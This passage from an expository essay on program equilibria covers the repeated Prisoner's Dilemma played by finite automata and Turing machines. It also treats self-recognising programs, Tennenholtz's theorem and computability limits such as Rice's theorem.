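| All states so far, with the same action required after bisimilar sequences | Yes |
| The facts that held in each state so far | Yes |

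Strategies that depend on states are the standard model in computer science, so the negative result is awkward for verification tools. If player 3 could see actions, merging would do no harm, because the actions would show who had switched. If player 3 could see only the facts in each state, neither version of the game would have an equilibrium, because player 3 couldn't tell who had switched even before the merger. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a history records every action, so merging would do no harm there.

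With two players, equilibria survive even under the standard model if the players' goals depend only on the facts in each state, but they can disappear if goals depend on the actions. In another of the paper's examples, player 1 can deviate in two ways that require different punishments, and merging the states hides which deviation occurred.

Gutierrez and colleagues leave open whether bisimilarity is the right notion of equivalence for games, but Brihaye and Goeminne show that when players take turns, merging bisimilar states preserves the possible results of subgame perfect equilibria. This holds as long as merged states belong to the same player and each player's payoff is the same in equivalent courses of play. The result fits the explanation above, because when only one player moves at a time, it is always clear who deviated.

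## When the machinery matters although nobody reads it

The payoff-invariance argument, which shows that functionally equivalent programs receive the same payoffs, assumes that computation doesn't reduce those payoffs. If players' machinery does reduce their payoffs, this can undermine cooperation even though neither player sees the other's machine.

### How Tit for Tat unravels

In the model of Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, players choose finite automata for the infinitely repeated game. Each player cares first about the average payoff and uses the number of states only to break ties. The idea is that a player pays a tiny fee in every round for each state in the machine, whether or not the machine ever enters it. (Rubinstein's payoffs are all 1 lower than the ones used here, which doesn't affect the results.)

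Suppose both players use the two-state machine for Tit for Tat. They cooperate in every round and average 3. Neither machine ever enters its defecting state, so player 1 can delete that state and save the fee. This leaves a one-state machine that always cooperates, and player 1 still averages 3. But player 2 can now switch to a one-state machine that always defects, and average 4. Player 1 then averages 0 and does better by switching to the same machine, which leaves both players averaging 1. This pair is stable because neither player can raise their average or use fewer states.

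Grim Trigger fails in the same way. In both cases the punishing state goes unused because it works as a deterrent, so it looks wasteful. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and human abilities that decay when nobody uses them.

A threat can survive if it relies on a state the machine needs anyway. In the next example, both players use this machine, but one starts in Give and the other in Take.

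| State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give | C | Take | Take |
| Take | D | Give | Take |

The players take turns earning 4 and 0, so each averages 2. If one player doesn't cooperate on their turn, the other's machine stays in Take and keeps defecting. Neither player can do as well with a single state, because always defecting averages 1 and always cooperating averages 1.5.

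### Why mutual cooperation fails

Rubinstein requires that neither player wants to change machines at any point in the game, so a machine can't contain a state that it will never use again. Since the machines are finite, play must eventually settle into a cycle. Rubinstein proves that the players never cooperate in the same round of this cycle. He shows that either both always defect, or exactly one cooperates in each round and both earn an average payoff of more than 1.

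First, the players must change their actions at the same time. Suppose player 1 switches from C to D while player 2 repeats the same action. If player 2 uses an extra state just to keep track of the round, player 2 can drop it, because player 1's switch already provides this information. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, compares this to two paratroopers, one of whom has to jump after counting to 100 and the other after counting to 101. The second can watch the first instead of counting. So a cycle with mutual cooperation can otherwise contain only mutual defection.

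The second step rules out these cycles as well. A player who defects in a cooperative round gains 1. Every state of the opponent's machine is in the cycle, so the machine can only respond by jumping to another point in the cycle, which skips some rounds. This deters the player only if the player's average payoff in the skipped rounds is higher than in the cycle as a whole.

We can shorten this stretch so that it ends in a cooperative round, since removing rounds of mutual defection from the end only raises its average. The same reasoning applies to a defection in that last round, which gives another stretch with an above-average payoff, and so on. The cycle has finitely many cooperative rounds, so the stretches eventually return to a round where one of them began. Starting with that one, the stretches up to the return cover the cycle a whole number of times, so their combined average payoff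 is exactly the cycle's average. This contradicts the fact that each stretch has an above-average payoff.

### Showing the threat first

Abreu and Rubinstein (1988) relaxed the requirement. In their version, which Rubinstein's book sets out, players choose their machines before the first round and can't change them later. A state is then worth keeping even if the machine uses it only once. The following machine starts in Punish.

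| State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish | D | Punish | Cooperate |
| Cooperate | C | Cooperate | Punish |

Two copies of this machine both defect in round 1 and cooperate from then on, so each player earns 1 in that round and 3 in every later one. Neither player can drop a state without lowering their average payoff. A machine that always cooperates would keep the opponent in Punish and earn 0 forever, and one that always defects would alternate between 1 and 4, for an average of 2.5.

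A larger machine wouldn't help either, because a defection that earns 4 leads to at least one round that pays at most 1. In the book, a payoff one round later counts δ times as much, so defecting and then returning to cooperation is unprofitable if 4 + δ < 3 + 3δ, which holds when δ > ½.

Under the 1986 rule this pair would fail, because neither player expects to use Punish again after round 1 and each would delete it. Cooperation therefore depends on whether players can rebuild their machines during the game.

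Even under the weaker rule, complexity costs restrict the possible equilibria. In equilibrium, both machines must have the same number of states, because a best response never needs more states than the opponent's machine has. One state for each of the opponent's states is enough to track which one the opponent is in.

### A more careful way to simplify

Player 1 was short-sighted to delete the punishing state, since this gave player 2 a reason to defect. *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* (Chen 2010) assumes that players simplify a machine only if the resulting pair of machines is still a Nash equilibrium in payoffs. A lean equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which neither player can simplify their machine in this way.

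Two Grim Trigger machines form a lean equilibrium. Any simpler machine has only one state, and it would have to always cooperate to keep the payoff of 3. The opponent could then gain by defecting, so the player keeps the second state. The same argument works for Tit for Tat.

Some lean equilibria have machines with many states that all choose the same action. Suppose the players repeat a cycle of three rounds in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 defects only in the third. Player 1's average payoff is 2 and player 2's is 10/3. Player 1 could produce the same moves with one state, but needs to count the rounds to make sure player 2 doesn't defect more often. Chen shows that this is a lean equilibrium if the states used only for permanent punishment don't count towards complexity.

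Chen's rule seems most convincing when an opponent would find out about the missing state. An opponent who sees only moves could find out only by risking a defection. But the last steps of the unravelling also depend on the opponent finding out, since player 2 starts to defect only after somehow learning that player 1 can no longer punish.

### Machine games

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) extends the idea of costly computation from finite automata to programs. In its machine games, each player chooses a Turing machine that takes the player's private information as input and returns an action. A complexity function assigns each pair of machine and input a number, which might represent running time, memory or program size. A player's utility depends on everyone's private information, actions and complexity, so a player might care about being faster than an opponent.

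In one of their examples, a single player sees a large odd number and can say whether it is prime. The player gets 2 for a correct answer, loses 1,000 for a wrong one, and gets 1 for declining to answer. Suppose computation doesn't affect the payoff unless it exceeds a time limit, in which case the player loses 2. Two programs that always answer correctly compute the same function, but if only one of them finishes in time, the player gets 2 by using it and 0 by using the other. A player who has only the slow program should decline to answer and get 1.

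This means payoffs no longer depend only on moves, so the payoff-invariance argument fails. Equilibria between programs can now be strict, because a padded copy may earn less than the original.

The problem is milder for finite automata. Since players can always merge redundant states, an analyst could still ignore the machines' details and assign a penalty to each strategy. But no algorithm can find the shortest equivalent of every program, so a player penalized for program length may be unable to avoid being penalized for padding.

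Halpern and Pass also apply their framework to a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, N. The payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, −3 each for mutual defection, and 5 for the defector and −5 for the cooperator when only one player defects. Payoffs are discounted by a factor δ each round. The best response to Tit for Tat is to play Tit for Tat until the last round and then defect, which gains 2δᴺ. But this requires a player to keep track of the round number. If δ = 0.9 and there are 50 rounds, the gain is only about 0.01, so even a small penalty for using memory outweighs it. They prove that two Tit for Tat players are in equilibrium if the penalty is at least 2δᴺ, N is greater than 2, and δ is between 0.5 and 1.

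A penalty for memory protects Tit for Tat in Halpern and Pass's model but destroys it in Rubinstein's. Rubinstein penalizes the second state of Tit for Tat, while Halpern and Pass supply the opponent's last move as input and penalize only the counter that tracks the round number. I would therefore be cautious about predictions from either model without evidence about which computations are actually a burden to players. Halpern and Pass suggest an experiment in which players can see how many rounds remain. If this changed their behaviour, it would suggest that remembering the round number is a burden.

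A game can also have no equilibrium when players' payoffs include a penalty that depends on how they choose their moves. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities. If randomising carries a larger penalty than playing a fixed move, each player would rather play whatever beats the opponent's most likely move. But no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium.

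### Using up an opponent's states

Another approach limits how many states a player's machine can have, without reducing the player's payoff for each state used. In a game of ten rounds, a player facing Grim Trigger does best by cooperating nine times and then defecting. This takes ten states, because Grim Trigger cooperates in every round and the player's machine can identify the last round only by counting. A machine with nine states must be in the same state in round 10 as in some earlier round, so if it cooperated in all the earlier rounds, it cooperates again. Two Grim Trigger machines are therefore in equilibrium if neither player can use more than nine states.

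More surprisingly, Neyman proved in 1985 that cooperation can survive even when the machines have far more states than the game has rounds. For any whole number k, if the game has enough rounds T and both limits on the number of states lie between T^(1/k) and Tᵏ, there is a mixed-strategy equilibrium with payoffs within 1/k of those for mutual cooperation. With k = 3, for example, the machines can have up to T³ states.

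The equilibrium uses up the machines' states, leaving too few to count the rounds. Each player begins by encoding a random message in its moves, and the other has to repeat it. Ten moves can encode 1,024 different messages, and a machine needs enough states to handle any of them. If both players reply correctly, they cooperate for most of the remaining game, and otherwise they defect.

Rubinstein's book illustrates this with a simpler game, in which players can send messages directly and choose in each round whether to stop or continue. Each player earns 3 in every round in which both continue. A player who stops alone earns 5 in that round, and the game ends. Suppose there are 11 rounds and 100 possible messages, and each machine can have at most 102 states. A machine needs one state to begin, one for each message, and one to stop the game if the other player replies incorrectly.

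A player who wants to stop in the last round after one particular message has to take ten of the machine's states away from other messages. This gains 2 points if that message arrives, which has a 1 in 100 chance. But there is a 10 in 100 chance of receiving a message that the machine can no longer answer properly. The opponent then stops the game early, and the player loses most of the 33 points available from playing to the end.

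Cooperation disappears again if the machines are large enough. In a game of T rounds there are 2ᵀ − 1 possible records of the opponent's earlier moves, including the empty one. A machine with a state for each record can carry out any strategy, and Neyman notes that with limits this large the equilibria are the same as in the unrestricted game. This takes 1,023 states for ten rounds and more than 10³⁰ for 100. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the positive result to other two-player games and shows that it is enough for one of the two limits to grow more slowly than exponentially, provided both are at least as large as the number of rounds.

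In *On Play by Means of Computing Machines*, Megiddo and Wigderson (1986) studied play by Turing machines with a limited number of states. A Turing machine can keep a counter on its tape, so this limit restricts the length of its instructions more than its memory. To defect only in the last round, the machine must still identify that round. There are only finitely many machines with a given number of states, so without outside information they can identify only finitely many round numbers.

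These limits affect a different part of the payoff-invariance argument, because a player can no longer replace a machine with any padded copy. The copy may be too large. The best response may be too large as well, which is why new equilibria appear. Payoffs still depend only on moves, so two functionally equivalent machines within the limit earn the same.

### Objections to the exhaustion argument

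Mor and Rosenschein object in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* that patterns of moves designed to exhaust a machine would fail if there were any noise. For example, if 20 moves have to be correct and each has a 1% chance of error, about 18% of matches will contain at least one error. The players would then defect even though both had tried to cooperate.

Mor and Rosenschein propose a model in which the game lasts for a fixed number of clock ticks and each comparison takes one tick. Grim Trigger needs one comparison per round to check the opponent's last move. A player who also wants to check whether it is the last round needs a second comparison and misses a move, which triggers punishment. The model avoids complicated messages, but a single error still leads to permanent defection, so it only partly resolves their own objection.

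Rubinstein has a more basic doubt that a shortage of states is the main explanation, because people probably wouldn't stop immediately in the stopping game even if it were short and they had plenty of time to think. I find this a persuasive criticism of the theory as an account of human behaviour, though it doesn't affect the mathematical result.

### Drift and indirect invasion

Machinery can also matter in a population where successful strategies spread and mutations occasionally produce new ones. A mutant is neutral if it earns the same payoff as the population's existing strategy. Its numbers can then rise or fall by chance, which is called drift.

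García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, use Tit for Tat to show how a mutant that behaves like the rest of a population can make it vulnerable. Always Cooperate is a neutral mutant in a population of Tit for Tat, since everyone still cooperates in every round. If Always Cooperate becomes common enough, Always Defect can invade by exploiting it. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion, because Always Defect could not have invaded without Always Cooperate.

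Suppose each match continues after every round with probability 0.9, so it lasts ten rounds on average. The existing players earn 30 per match. A rare defector earns 40 against Always Cooperate but only 4 + 9 = 13 against Tit for Tat. If x is the share of Always Cooperate, the defector does better than the existing players when 13 + 27x > 30, so when x is above about 63%.

Drift can also lead a population out of defection. In a population of Always Defect, a mutant that defects in the first round and then copies its opponent is neutral, so it can spread by drift. A second mutant that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent earns 27 on average against the first mutant and 8.1 against Always Defect. The existing players earn 10, so the second mutant can invade once the first makes up just over 10% of the population.

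*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that, if matches are likely enough to continue, every equilibrium has a path like this out of it. Some neutral mutant can always drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. The theorem does not show how quickly a population will take these paths.

Small complexity costs don't remove the problem. In a population of Tit for Tat, they would give Always Cooperate a slight advantage, because it needs only one state. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) finds that with such costs, only Always Defect is evolutionarily stable, meaning it does strictly better than any sufficiently rare mutant. But if the costs are small enough, indirect invasions through almost neutral mutants still play an important part.

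The 2018 paper tests the theory with computer simulations of evolving strategies. One algorithm picks out transitions between the most common strategies, and another checks whether those strategies are Nash equilibria. As the theory predicts, populations move between equilibria with different levels of cooperation. García and van Veelen argue that this instability occurs however the strategies are represented, but that the way mutations explore the possible strategies strongly affects the level of cooperation.

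### Equivalent machines with different mutants

Mutations can also make functionally equivalent machines behave differently. For example, machines A and B both start in state 1 and stay there, cooperating in every round. Each also has an unreachable state 2, which would lead to state 1 after a cooperation and back to itself after a defection. State 2 cooperates in machine A but defects in machine B.

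Suppose a mutation changes one action or one transition. Each machine has two actions and four transitions, so there are six possible mutations.

| Strategy after one mutation | Mutations of A | Mutations of B |
|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 5 | 3 |
| Always Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for Tat | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperate first, then do the opposite of the opponent's last move while in state 1, and copy it while in state 2 | 0 | 1 |

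B becomes Tit for Tat if defection in state 1 leads to state 2. If cooperation leads there instead, B becomes the strategy in the last row, which alternates between cooperation and defection against Always Cooperate and averages 3.5. A can't become either strategy in one mutation, but a change to its unreachable state can turn it into B without affecting anyone's moves.

The payoff-invariance argument still holds for A and B in every match, but it does not extend to their descendants. A population may move from A to B without appearing to change, and then be one mutation away from strategies that were harder to reach from A.

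## Programs that cooperate with their own text

In the program game, a player has a good reason to submit a program that cooperates with its own text but defects against an equivalent program with different text, though the distinction can seem arbitrary. Two copies of such a program cooperate even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Howard published this program in 1988. Just before the paper went to print, Howard learned that R. Preston McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. The program appears again in Rubinstein's 1998 book and Tennenholtz's 2004 paper. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) calls it the earliest cooperative program equilibrium for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The setting comes from Ken Binmore, who suggested studying players who wear their programs' code numbers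 on their foreheads.

Howard first considers a program that simulates its opponent before choosing a move. If the opponent does the same, each program simulates the other forever. Comparing the programs' texts avoids this problem because the comparison always ends after finitely many steps.

### How a program can check for its own text

A program can't recognise an opponent with the same text by storing its own full text and comparing the opponent's text with that copy. The copy would be as long as the whole program, leaving no room for the instructions that do the comparing.

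Some versions of the game avoid the problem by giving programs access to their own text. In Tennenholtz's programming language, P1 and P2 stand for the texts of the two players' programs, so a program can just cooperate if P1 = P2 and defect otherwise. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* also gives programs this access, but points out that they don't need it, since a program can be written to reproduce its own text. Programmers call such a program a quine.

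Howard explains the trick with an algorithm in plain English. It consists of some instructions followed by a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check two things:

1. The opponent's text begins with the words in the quotation.
2. The rest of the opponent's text is those same words in quotation marks.

If both are true, the algorithm declares the two texts identical, and otherwise it declares them different.

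If A stands for the instructions, the whole text is A"A". The algorithm checks the first part of the opponent's text against A and the rest against A in quotation marks, using the same stored copy of A both times. If A has 400 characters, the algorithm can check all 802 characters of the text with a stored copy of only 400. A wrong letter in either part fails the corresponding check, so only A"A" passes both.

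Howard's appendix does the same in 37 lines of BASIC. The first 18 lines are the instructions, the next 18 store those lines as data, and the last line marks the end. The program compares the stored lines with the opponent's text twice, first as they are and then with the word DATA in front of each.

Nakayama derives the self-recognising program from the recursion theorem. By this theorem, for any computable function h with two inputs, there is a program x such that φₓ(y) = h(x, y) for every y. In effect, a programmer can write a program that uses its own code number. To get a self-recognising program, let h(x, y) be C if x = y and D otherwise.

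The theorem works for any other relation between x and y that a machine can decide. But Nakayama warns that the resulting cooperation may not be mutual. For example, a program that cooperated with every text no longer than its own would also cooperate with "return D".

### Why two copies form an equilibrium

Let x be a self-recognising program. The table shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column.

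| | return C | return D | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| return C | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| return D | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| x | 4 | 1 | 3 |

If both players submit x, each earns 3. If one player switches to any other text, the opponent's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Two copies of x are therefore a program equilibrium.

Defection still earns more than cooperation against any given move by the opponent. But the players choose programs, and x's move depends on the program it faces. A player who replaces x with "return D" gains nothing, because the opponent then defects too.

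This equilibrium is strict because switching to any other program lowers a player's payoff by at least 2. Even a padded copy of x earns less against x than x does, whereas it would earn the same if opponents saw only moves.

Two copies of "return D" are also an equilibrium, but Nakayama shows that a population of these programs is not evolutionarily stable. A few copies of x would earn 1 against the defectors, as the defectors do against each other, and 3 against other copies of x.

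Howard illustrates this with an imaginary tournament in which five self-recognising programs and five that always defect each play every other program once. Each player earns 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player 0. Each defector earns 1 in all nine of its games, for a total of 9. Each self-recognising program earns 2 in each of its four games against the other self-recognising programs and 1 in each of its five games against defectors, for a total of 13.

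The copies would beat the defectors even if there were only two of them. With k copies among the ten programs, each copy earns 2(k − 1) + (10 − k) = k + 8. A single copy therefore earns 9, the same as each defector, while two copies earn 10 each.

J. Graaskamp's entry in Axelrod's first tournaments also tried to recognise its twin, but had to do so from the first 56 moves. A program that can read its opponent's text can do this before any moves are played.

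### Tennenholtz's theorem

Comparing texts can support many other results besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz's theorem uses two conditions on payoffs:

- They are feasible if the players can produce them with some combination of strategies, which may be random.
- They are individually rational if each player earns at least their threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the worst the opponent can do is defect, and the best response to that earns 1.

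The theorem states that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are both feasible and individually rational.

To prove that all such payoffs are possible, Tennenholtz has every player submit the same text. It lists the strategy each player should use and the strategies the others would use to hold that player to their threat point. The rules give each program the identity of the player who submitted it, and the program compares the other texts with its own. If they all match, it uses its player's listed strategy. If one player has submitted something else, it uses the strategy listed for punishing that player, who then earns no more than their threat point and so gains nothing.

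For example, the text might have player 1 cooperate and player 2 cooperate with probability ½. Player 1 then earns 1.5 on average and player 2 earns 3.5. This is an equilibrium despite being lopsided, because player 1 would earn at most 1 by submitting anything else. Payoffs of 0 and 4 are impossible in equilibrium, because player 1 can guarantee at least 1 by submitting "return D".

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, specify that "feasible" payoffs here are those the players can reach by randomising independently. This requirement excludes no payoffs in our Prisoner's Dilemma. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, player 1 earns 1 − p + 3q and player 2 earns 1 − q + 3p, and these formulas cover every weighted average of the four possible payoff pairs.

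It does matter in other games. Suppose two players earn 2 and 1 if both choose a, 1 and 2 if both choose b, and nothing if they choose differently. If one coin toss decides for both, each earns 1.5 on average. If they randomise independently, they will sometimes choose differently and earn nothing. They can avoid this only by settling on one action, which gives one player 2 and the other 1 every time.

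The theorem doesn't determine which of these equilibria the players will reach. The players also need to submit exactly the same text, which is harder than it seems.

### A few extra spaces

Howard points out that anyone can create a new self-recognising program by adding some spaces to one line and making the same change to the stored data. Let B be the instructions A with an extra space that doesn't change what they do, and let v be the program B"B". Program v recognises its own text, just as x does. But x and v don't recognise each other, so both defect and earn 1.

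In a tournament of ten self-recognising programs with Howard's payoffs, each program would earn 18 if all ten had the same text, 13 if there were five copies each of x and v, and 9 if all ten texts were different. Ten defectors would also earn 9 each.

A player who knew that the opponent had submitted v would do best to submit v too. But if the players with x and v both switched to the other's text at once, the texts would still differ. If each player instead chose at random among the same 100 versions, they would match only 1% of the time, and each would earn 1.02 on average. So to reach the equilibrium, the players seem to need some way to agree on a text beforehand.

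### The equivalent program that earns nothing

Suppose the programmer adds the space to the instructions but forgets to change the quotation. The result is B"A", which we can call z. It compares the opponent's text with A"A", so it cooperates with x and defects against everything else, including itself. Program x also cooperates only with x, so x and z are functionally equivalent. Changing an instruction but not the stored data in Howard's BASIC program would have the same effect.

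Nakayama shows what happens when a self-recognising program meets any such equivalent:

- z cooperates with x, because φ_z(x) = φₓ(x) = C.
- x defects against z, because the two texts are different.
- z defects against another copy of z, because φ_z(z) = φₓ(z) = D.

So when x plays z, x earns 4 and z earns 0, while two copies of z earn 1 each. By the padding lemma, infinitely many programs compute the same function as z. The next table again shows what the program in each row earns.

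| | x = A"A" | z = B"A" | v = B"B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = A"A" | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| z = B"A" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v = B"B" | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Program z, the edit that preserves x's function, does worse against x than program v, the edit that changes it, because z cooperates with x as x itself would, while v defects.

Nakayama describes z as altruistic because it sacrifices itself to x. This seems misleading if it refers to z's own conduct, since x would make the same move as z against any opponent. Their payoffs differ only because the opponent responds to them differently.

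The payoff-invariance argument fails here because it requires an opponent w to make the same move against x and z. This was guaranteed when w received only the history, but now w's input includes its opponent's text, so φ_w(x) can differ from φ_w(z). When w is x itself, φ_x(x) = C and φ_x(z) = D.

The argument still works for opponents that respond the same way to all functionally equivalent texts. For example, programs x and z both earn 1 against "return D" and 4 against "return C".

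Replacing a program with a functionally equivalent one can now also destroy an equilibrium. Two copies of x form an equilibrium, but if one player replaces x with z, that player earns 0 and would do better with almost any other program. Two copies of z aren't an equilibrium, because either player could switch to x and earn 4.

### Are two copies really two players?

One might object that two copies of a program are the same individual, so there is no genuine Prisoner's Dilemma between them. Howard replies that a more sophisticated program could ignore most of the opponent's text and compare only the subroutines that play the game. Two programs could then cooperate even if they were very different in other ways. They could even keep records of earlier games, as long as they didn't use those records in this one. Howard compares such programs to twins, who are separate individuals although they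 share their genes.

A critic could answer that the shared subroutine is the real player, but Howard's other example is harder to dismiss. In it, two programs, P and Q, cooperate with each other but not with copies of themselves. One way to write them is to give them different labels and have each cooperate only if the opponent's text differs from its own in the label and nowhere else. Two copies of P defect against each other, so P's cooperation with Q can't come from treating Q as a copy of itself. P and Q still form an equilibrium, because a player who switches to a different program gets at most 1.

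The payoffs also count against the objection. If two copies had a common interest, each would care about the sum of their payoffs. With Howard's numbers, this sum is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so each would cooperate without recognising the other. In the program game, each player cares only about their own payoff and can submit a different program, so they count as two players for the purposes of equilibrium even if they choose the same text.

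Comparing subroutines would also make cooperation less fragile, since extra spaces elsewhere in the program would no longer matter, but it would create a new risk. Suppose a program looks for the subroutine *shared*, and its opponent is the following program.

```
program m, input: opponent's text o
    move := shared(o)
    return D
```

Program m contains the subroutine and runs it, but ignores the result. An opponent that only checked for the subroutine would cooperate with m and earn 0.

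Biologists have considered a similar problem, the green-beard effect, in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them altruistic towards others with that label. A mutant with the label but not the altruism can exploit them. Howard notes that a self-recognising program is safe from such mutants because the label is the program itself. To be safe, a program that compares only subroutines must also be able to tell that the opponent's subroutine really decides the move. That would be easy if the rules required every program to leave the decision to a subroutine with a fixed name, but could be very difficult otherwise.

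### Languages, lists and similar texts

Later authors give more examples of this fragility. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) observes that a self-recognising program defects against a copy with a single added comment, and that versions in C++ and Python defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) note that two programs also defect against each other if they use different systems of code numbers. As Cooper and colleagues point out, the proof of Tennenholtz's theorem also relies on comparing texts, so its equilibria are just as fragile.

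A self-recognising program can also fail to cooperate with other kinds of programs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* considers four programs that use proofs or simulation to decide when to cooperate. All four can cooperate with each other, but the self-recognising program defects against each of them. Three of them defect against it too, and the fourth has only a small chance of cooperating with it.

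One possible repair is to give a program a list of texts to cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues warn that the list should contain only programs that would cooperate in return. If a new program cooperates with its own text and with x, but x cooperates only with its own text, the new program earns 0 against x. Programmers therefore have to draw up their lists together, or at least know how the other programs will respond to the new text. Barasz and colleagues object that this leaves all the reasoning about whom to trust to people outside the game. Nakayama replaces the list with a rule that accepts infinitely many padded copies, but by Rice's theorem no such rule can accept exactly the programs that compute a given function.

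A program can also cooperate with programs whose text is similar but not identical to its own. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that do this. In each of ten runs, two independently written programs played a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection; when only one defected, it received 5 and the other received 0. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

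This shows that programs with different texts can cooperate without their authors agreeing on anything beforehand, but it is weak evidence that they cooperated because they compared texts. The programs could also see the history, and the prompt suggested considering cooperation at first and using a strategy such as Tit for Tat if their analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that did only this would have cooperated in every round. A better test would pair these programs with opponents whose texts looked similar to theirs but that always defected.

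## Deciding whether two programs play the same strategy

A self-recognising program defects against a copy of itself that contains one extra space. The obvious fix is to compare functions instead of texts. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge give a program that cooperates if the opponent's text denotes the same strategy as its own, and defects otherwise. They call this test unrealistic because functional equivalence is undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer for every pair of texts.

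The repair would have another problem even if the test were possible. Suppose a programming language had an instruction that always reported correctly whether two programs were functionally equivalent. Let X be the repaired program, and let Y be X with an idle line added. If X and Y compute the same function, they cooperate with each other, which is consistent. If they compute different functions, X cooperates with X while Y defects against X, so their functions do differ, which is also consistent. The programs' instructions therefore don't determine whether X and Y cooperate.

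### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, applies to any property that some computable functions have and others lack. No program that always halts can correctly decide, for every program text, whether the function computed by that program has the property. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, calls the theorem a source of many impossibility results.

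Suppose x is an always-halting program that cooperates with exactly the programs that are functionally equivalent to x. Computing the function φₓ is a property that x has and "return D" lacks, and running x against any opponent would decide whether the opponent has it. By Rice's theorem, no always-halting program can decide such a property, so x can't exist.

The reason is the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program g and input i, whether g eventually stops on i. For any g and i, we can write the following program.

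```
program y, input: opponent's text o
    run g on i and ignore the result
    return the move that x makes against o
```

If g stops on i, the first line of y doesn't change the action y returns, so y is functionally equivalent to x. If g runs forever, y never returns an action. x would therefore cooperate with y in the first case and defect in the second, and we could solve the halting problem by looking at x's move.

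Rice's theorem shows that no single method can decide equivalence for every program an opponent might submit. We can still prove that some particular programs are equivalent, and this was easy for the two versions of Tit for Tat.

### Programs that respond only to the function

A player might use a cruder test, such as cooperating with every program that cooperates with "return C". This test still depends only on the function the opponent computes, so the player makes the same move against any two functionally equivalent opponents. Logicians call such a rule extensional, a term that *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) applies to operations on program codes.

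An extensional program that always halts must make the same move against every opponent. To prove this, suppose such a program x cooperates with program a but defects against program b. By the recursion theorem, a program can use its own text, so we can write the following program.

```
program e, input: opponent's text o
    if x cooperates with e: return the move that b makes against o
    otherwise: return the move that a makes against o
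```

If x cooperates with e, then e computes the same function as b, so x should have defected. If x defects against e, then e computes the same function as a, so x should have cooperated. Both cases are impossible, so x can't treat any two opponents differently.

If both players must submit programs of this kind, each is in effect choosing C or D, and the only equilibrium is mutual defection. The result also implies that any always-halting program that varies its move shares the weakness of self-recognising programs, because it must treat some pair of functionally equivalent opponents differently. A self-recognising program, for example, treats itself differently from the equivalent program it exploits. A better test can move this flaw to less common texts but can't remove it.

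### When every opponent halts

Requiring both players to submit programs that always halt doesn't remove the difficulty. If a and b always halt, then so does e, because x halts too. The proof therefore works even if x only has to treat equivalent always-halting opponents alike.

The situation changes if x must return an action against every opponent that always halts but may run forever on other texts.

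```
program k, input: opponent's text o
    return the move that o makes against "return C"
```

Program k's move varies, but it depends only on the opponent's function. The program doesn't always halt, because it runs forever if o never returns a move against "return C". It is also easy to exploit. An opponent that cooperates with the text "return C" and defects against every other text earns 4 against k, which earns 0.

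All programs of this kind have a similar limitation, by a theorem that Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1957. Ceitin obtained it independently in 1962 in a more general form, according to *Computable analysis on the space of marked groups* (2021). For our purposes, the theorem states that if x responds only to the functions of always-halting opponents, its move against each of them depends on only finitely many of that opponent's moves. Program k looks at one. Another program might look at a thousand, or at a number that varies with the opponent. (*Computability of simple games* (2007) applies the theorem elsewhere in game theory, to games that divide coalitions of players into winning and losing ones.)

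So x still can't recognise the programs that are equivalent to some always-halting program a. An opponent could make the same moves as a against the texts that x checks and different moves against others. We can also prove this directly with a variation of program e. Given a text of n symbols, the new e first runs x on e for n steps. If x has cooperated by then, e does the opposite of what a does, and otherwise it copies a. If x eventually cooperates with e, then e differs from a on long texts, so x has cooperated with a program that isn't equivalent to a. If x never cooperates with e, then e always copies a, so x has failed to cooperate with a program that is equivalent to a.

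Even if the rules instead let programs run forever and count this as defection, a program cannot reliably search until it confirms equivalence and then cooperate. John Myhill and John Shepherdson's 1955 theorem rules this out. *Some results related to the continuity problem* (2016) describes it as the corresponding result for functions that may have no value on some inputs. If an extensional program cooperates with an opponent, finitely many of the opponent's moves are enough to make it cooperate, so it also cooperates with programs that make the same moves in those cases and differ elsewhere.

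### Recognising padded relatives

A program can avoid these results by recognising only some of its equivalents. Nakayama does this with a kin-recognising program, which cooperates with programs that differ from it only in certain idle instructions.

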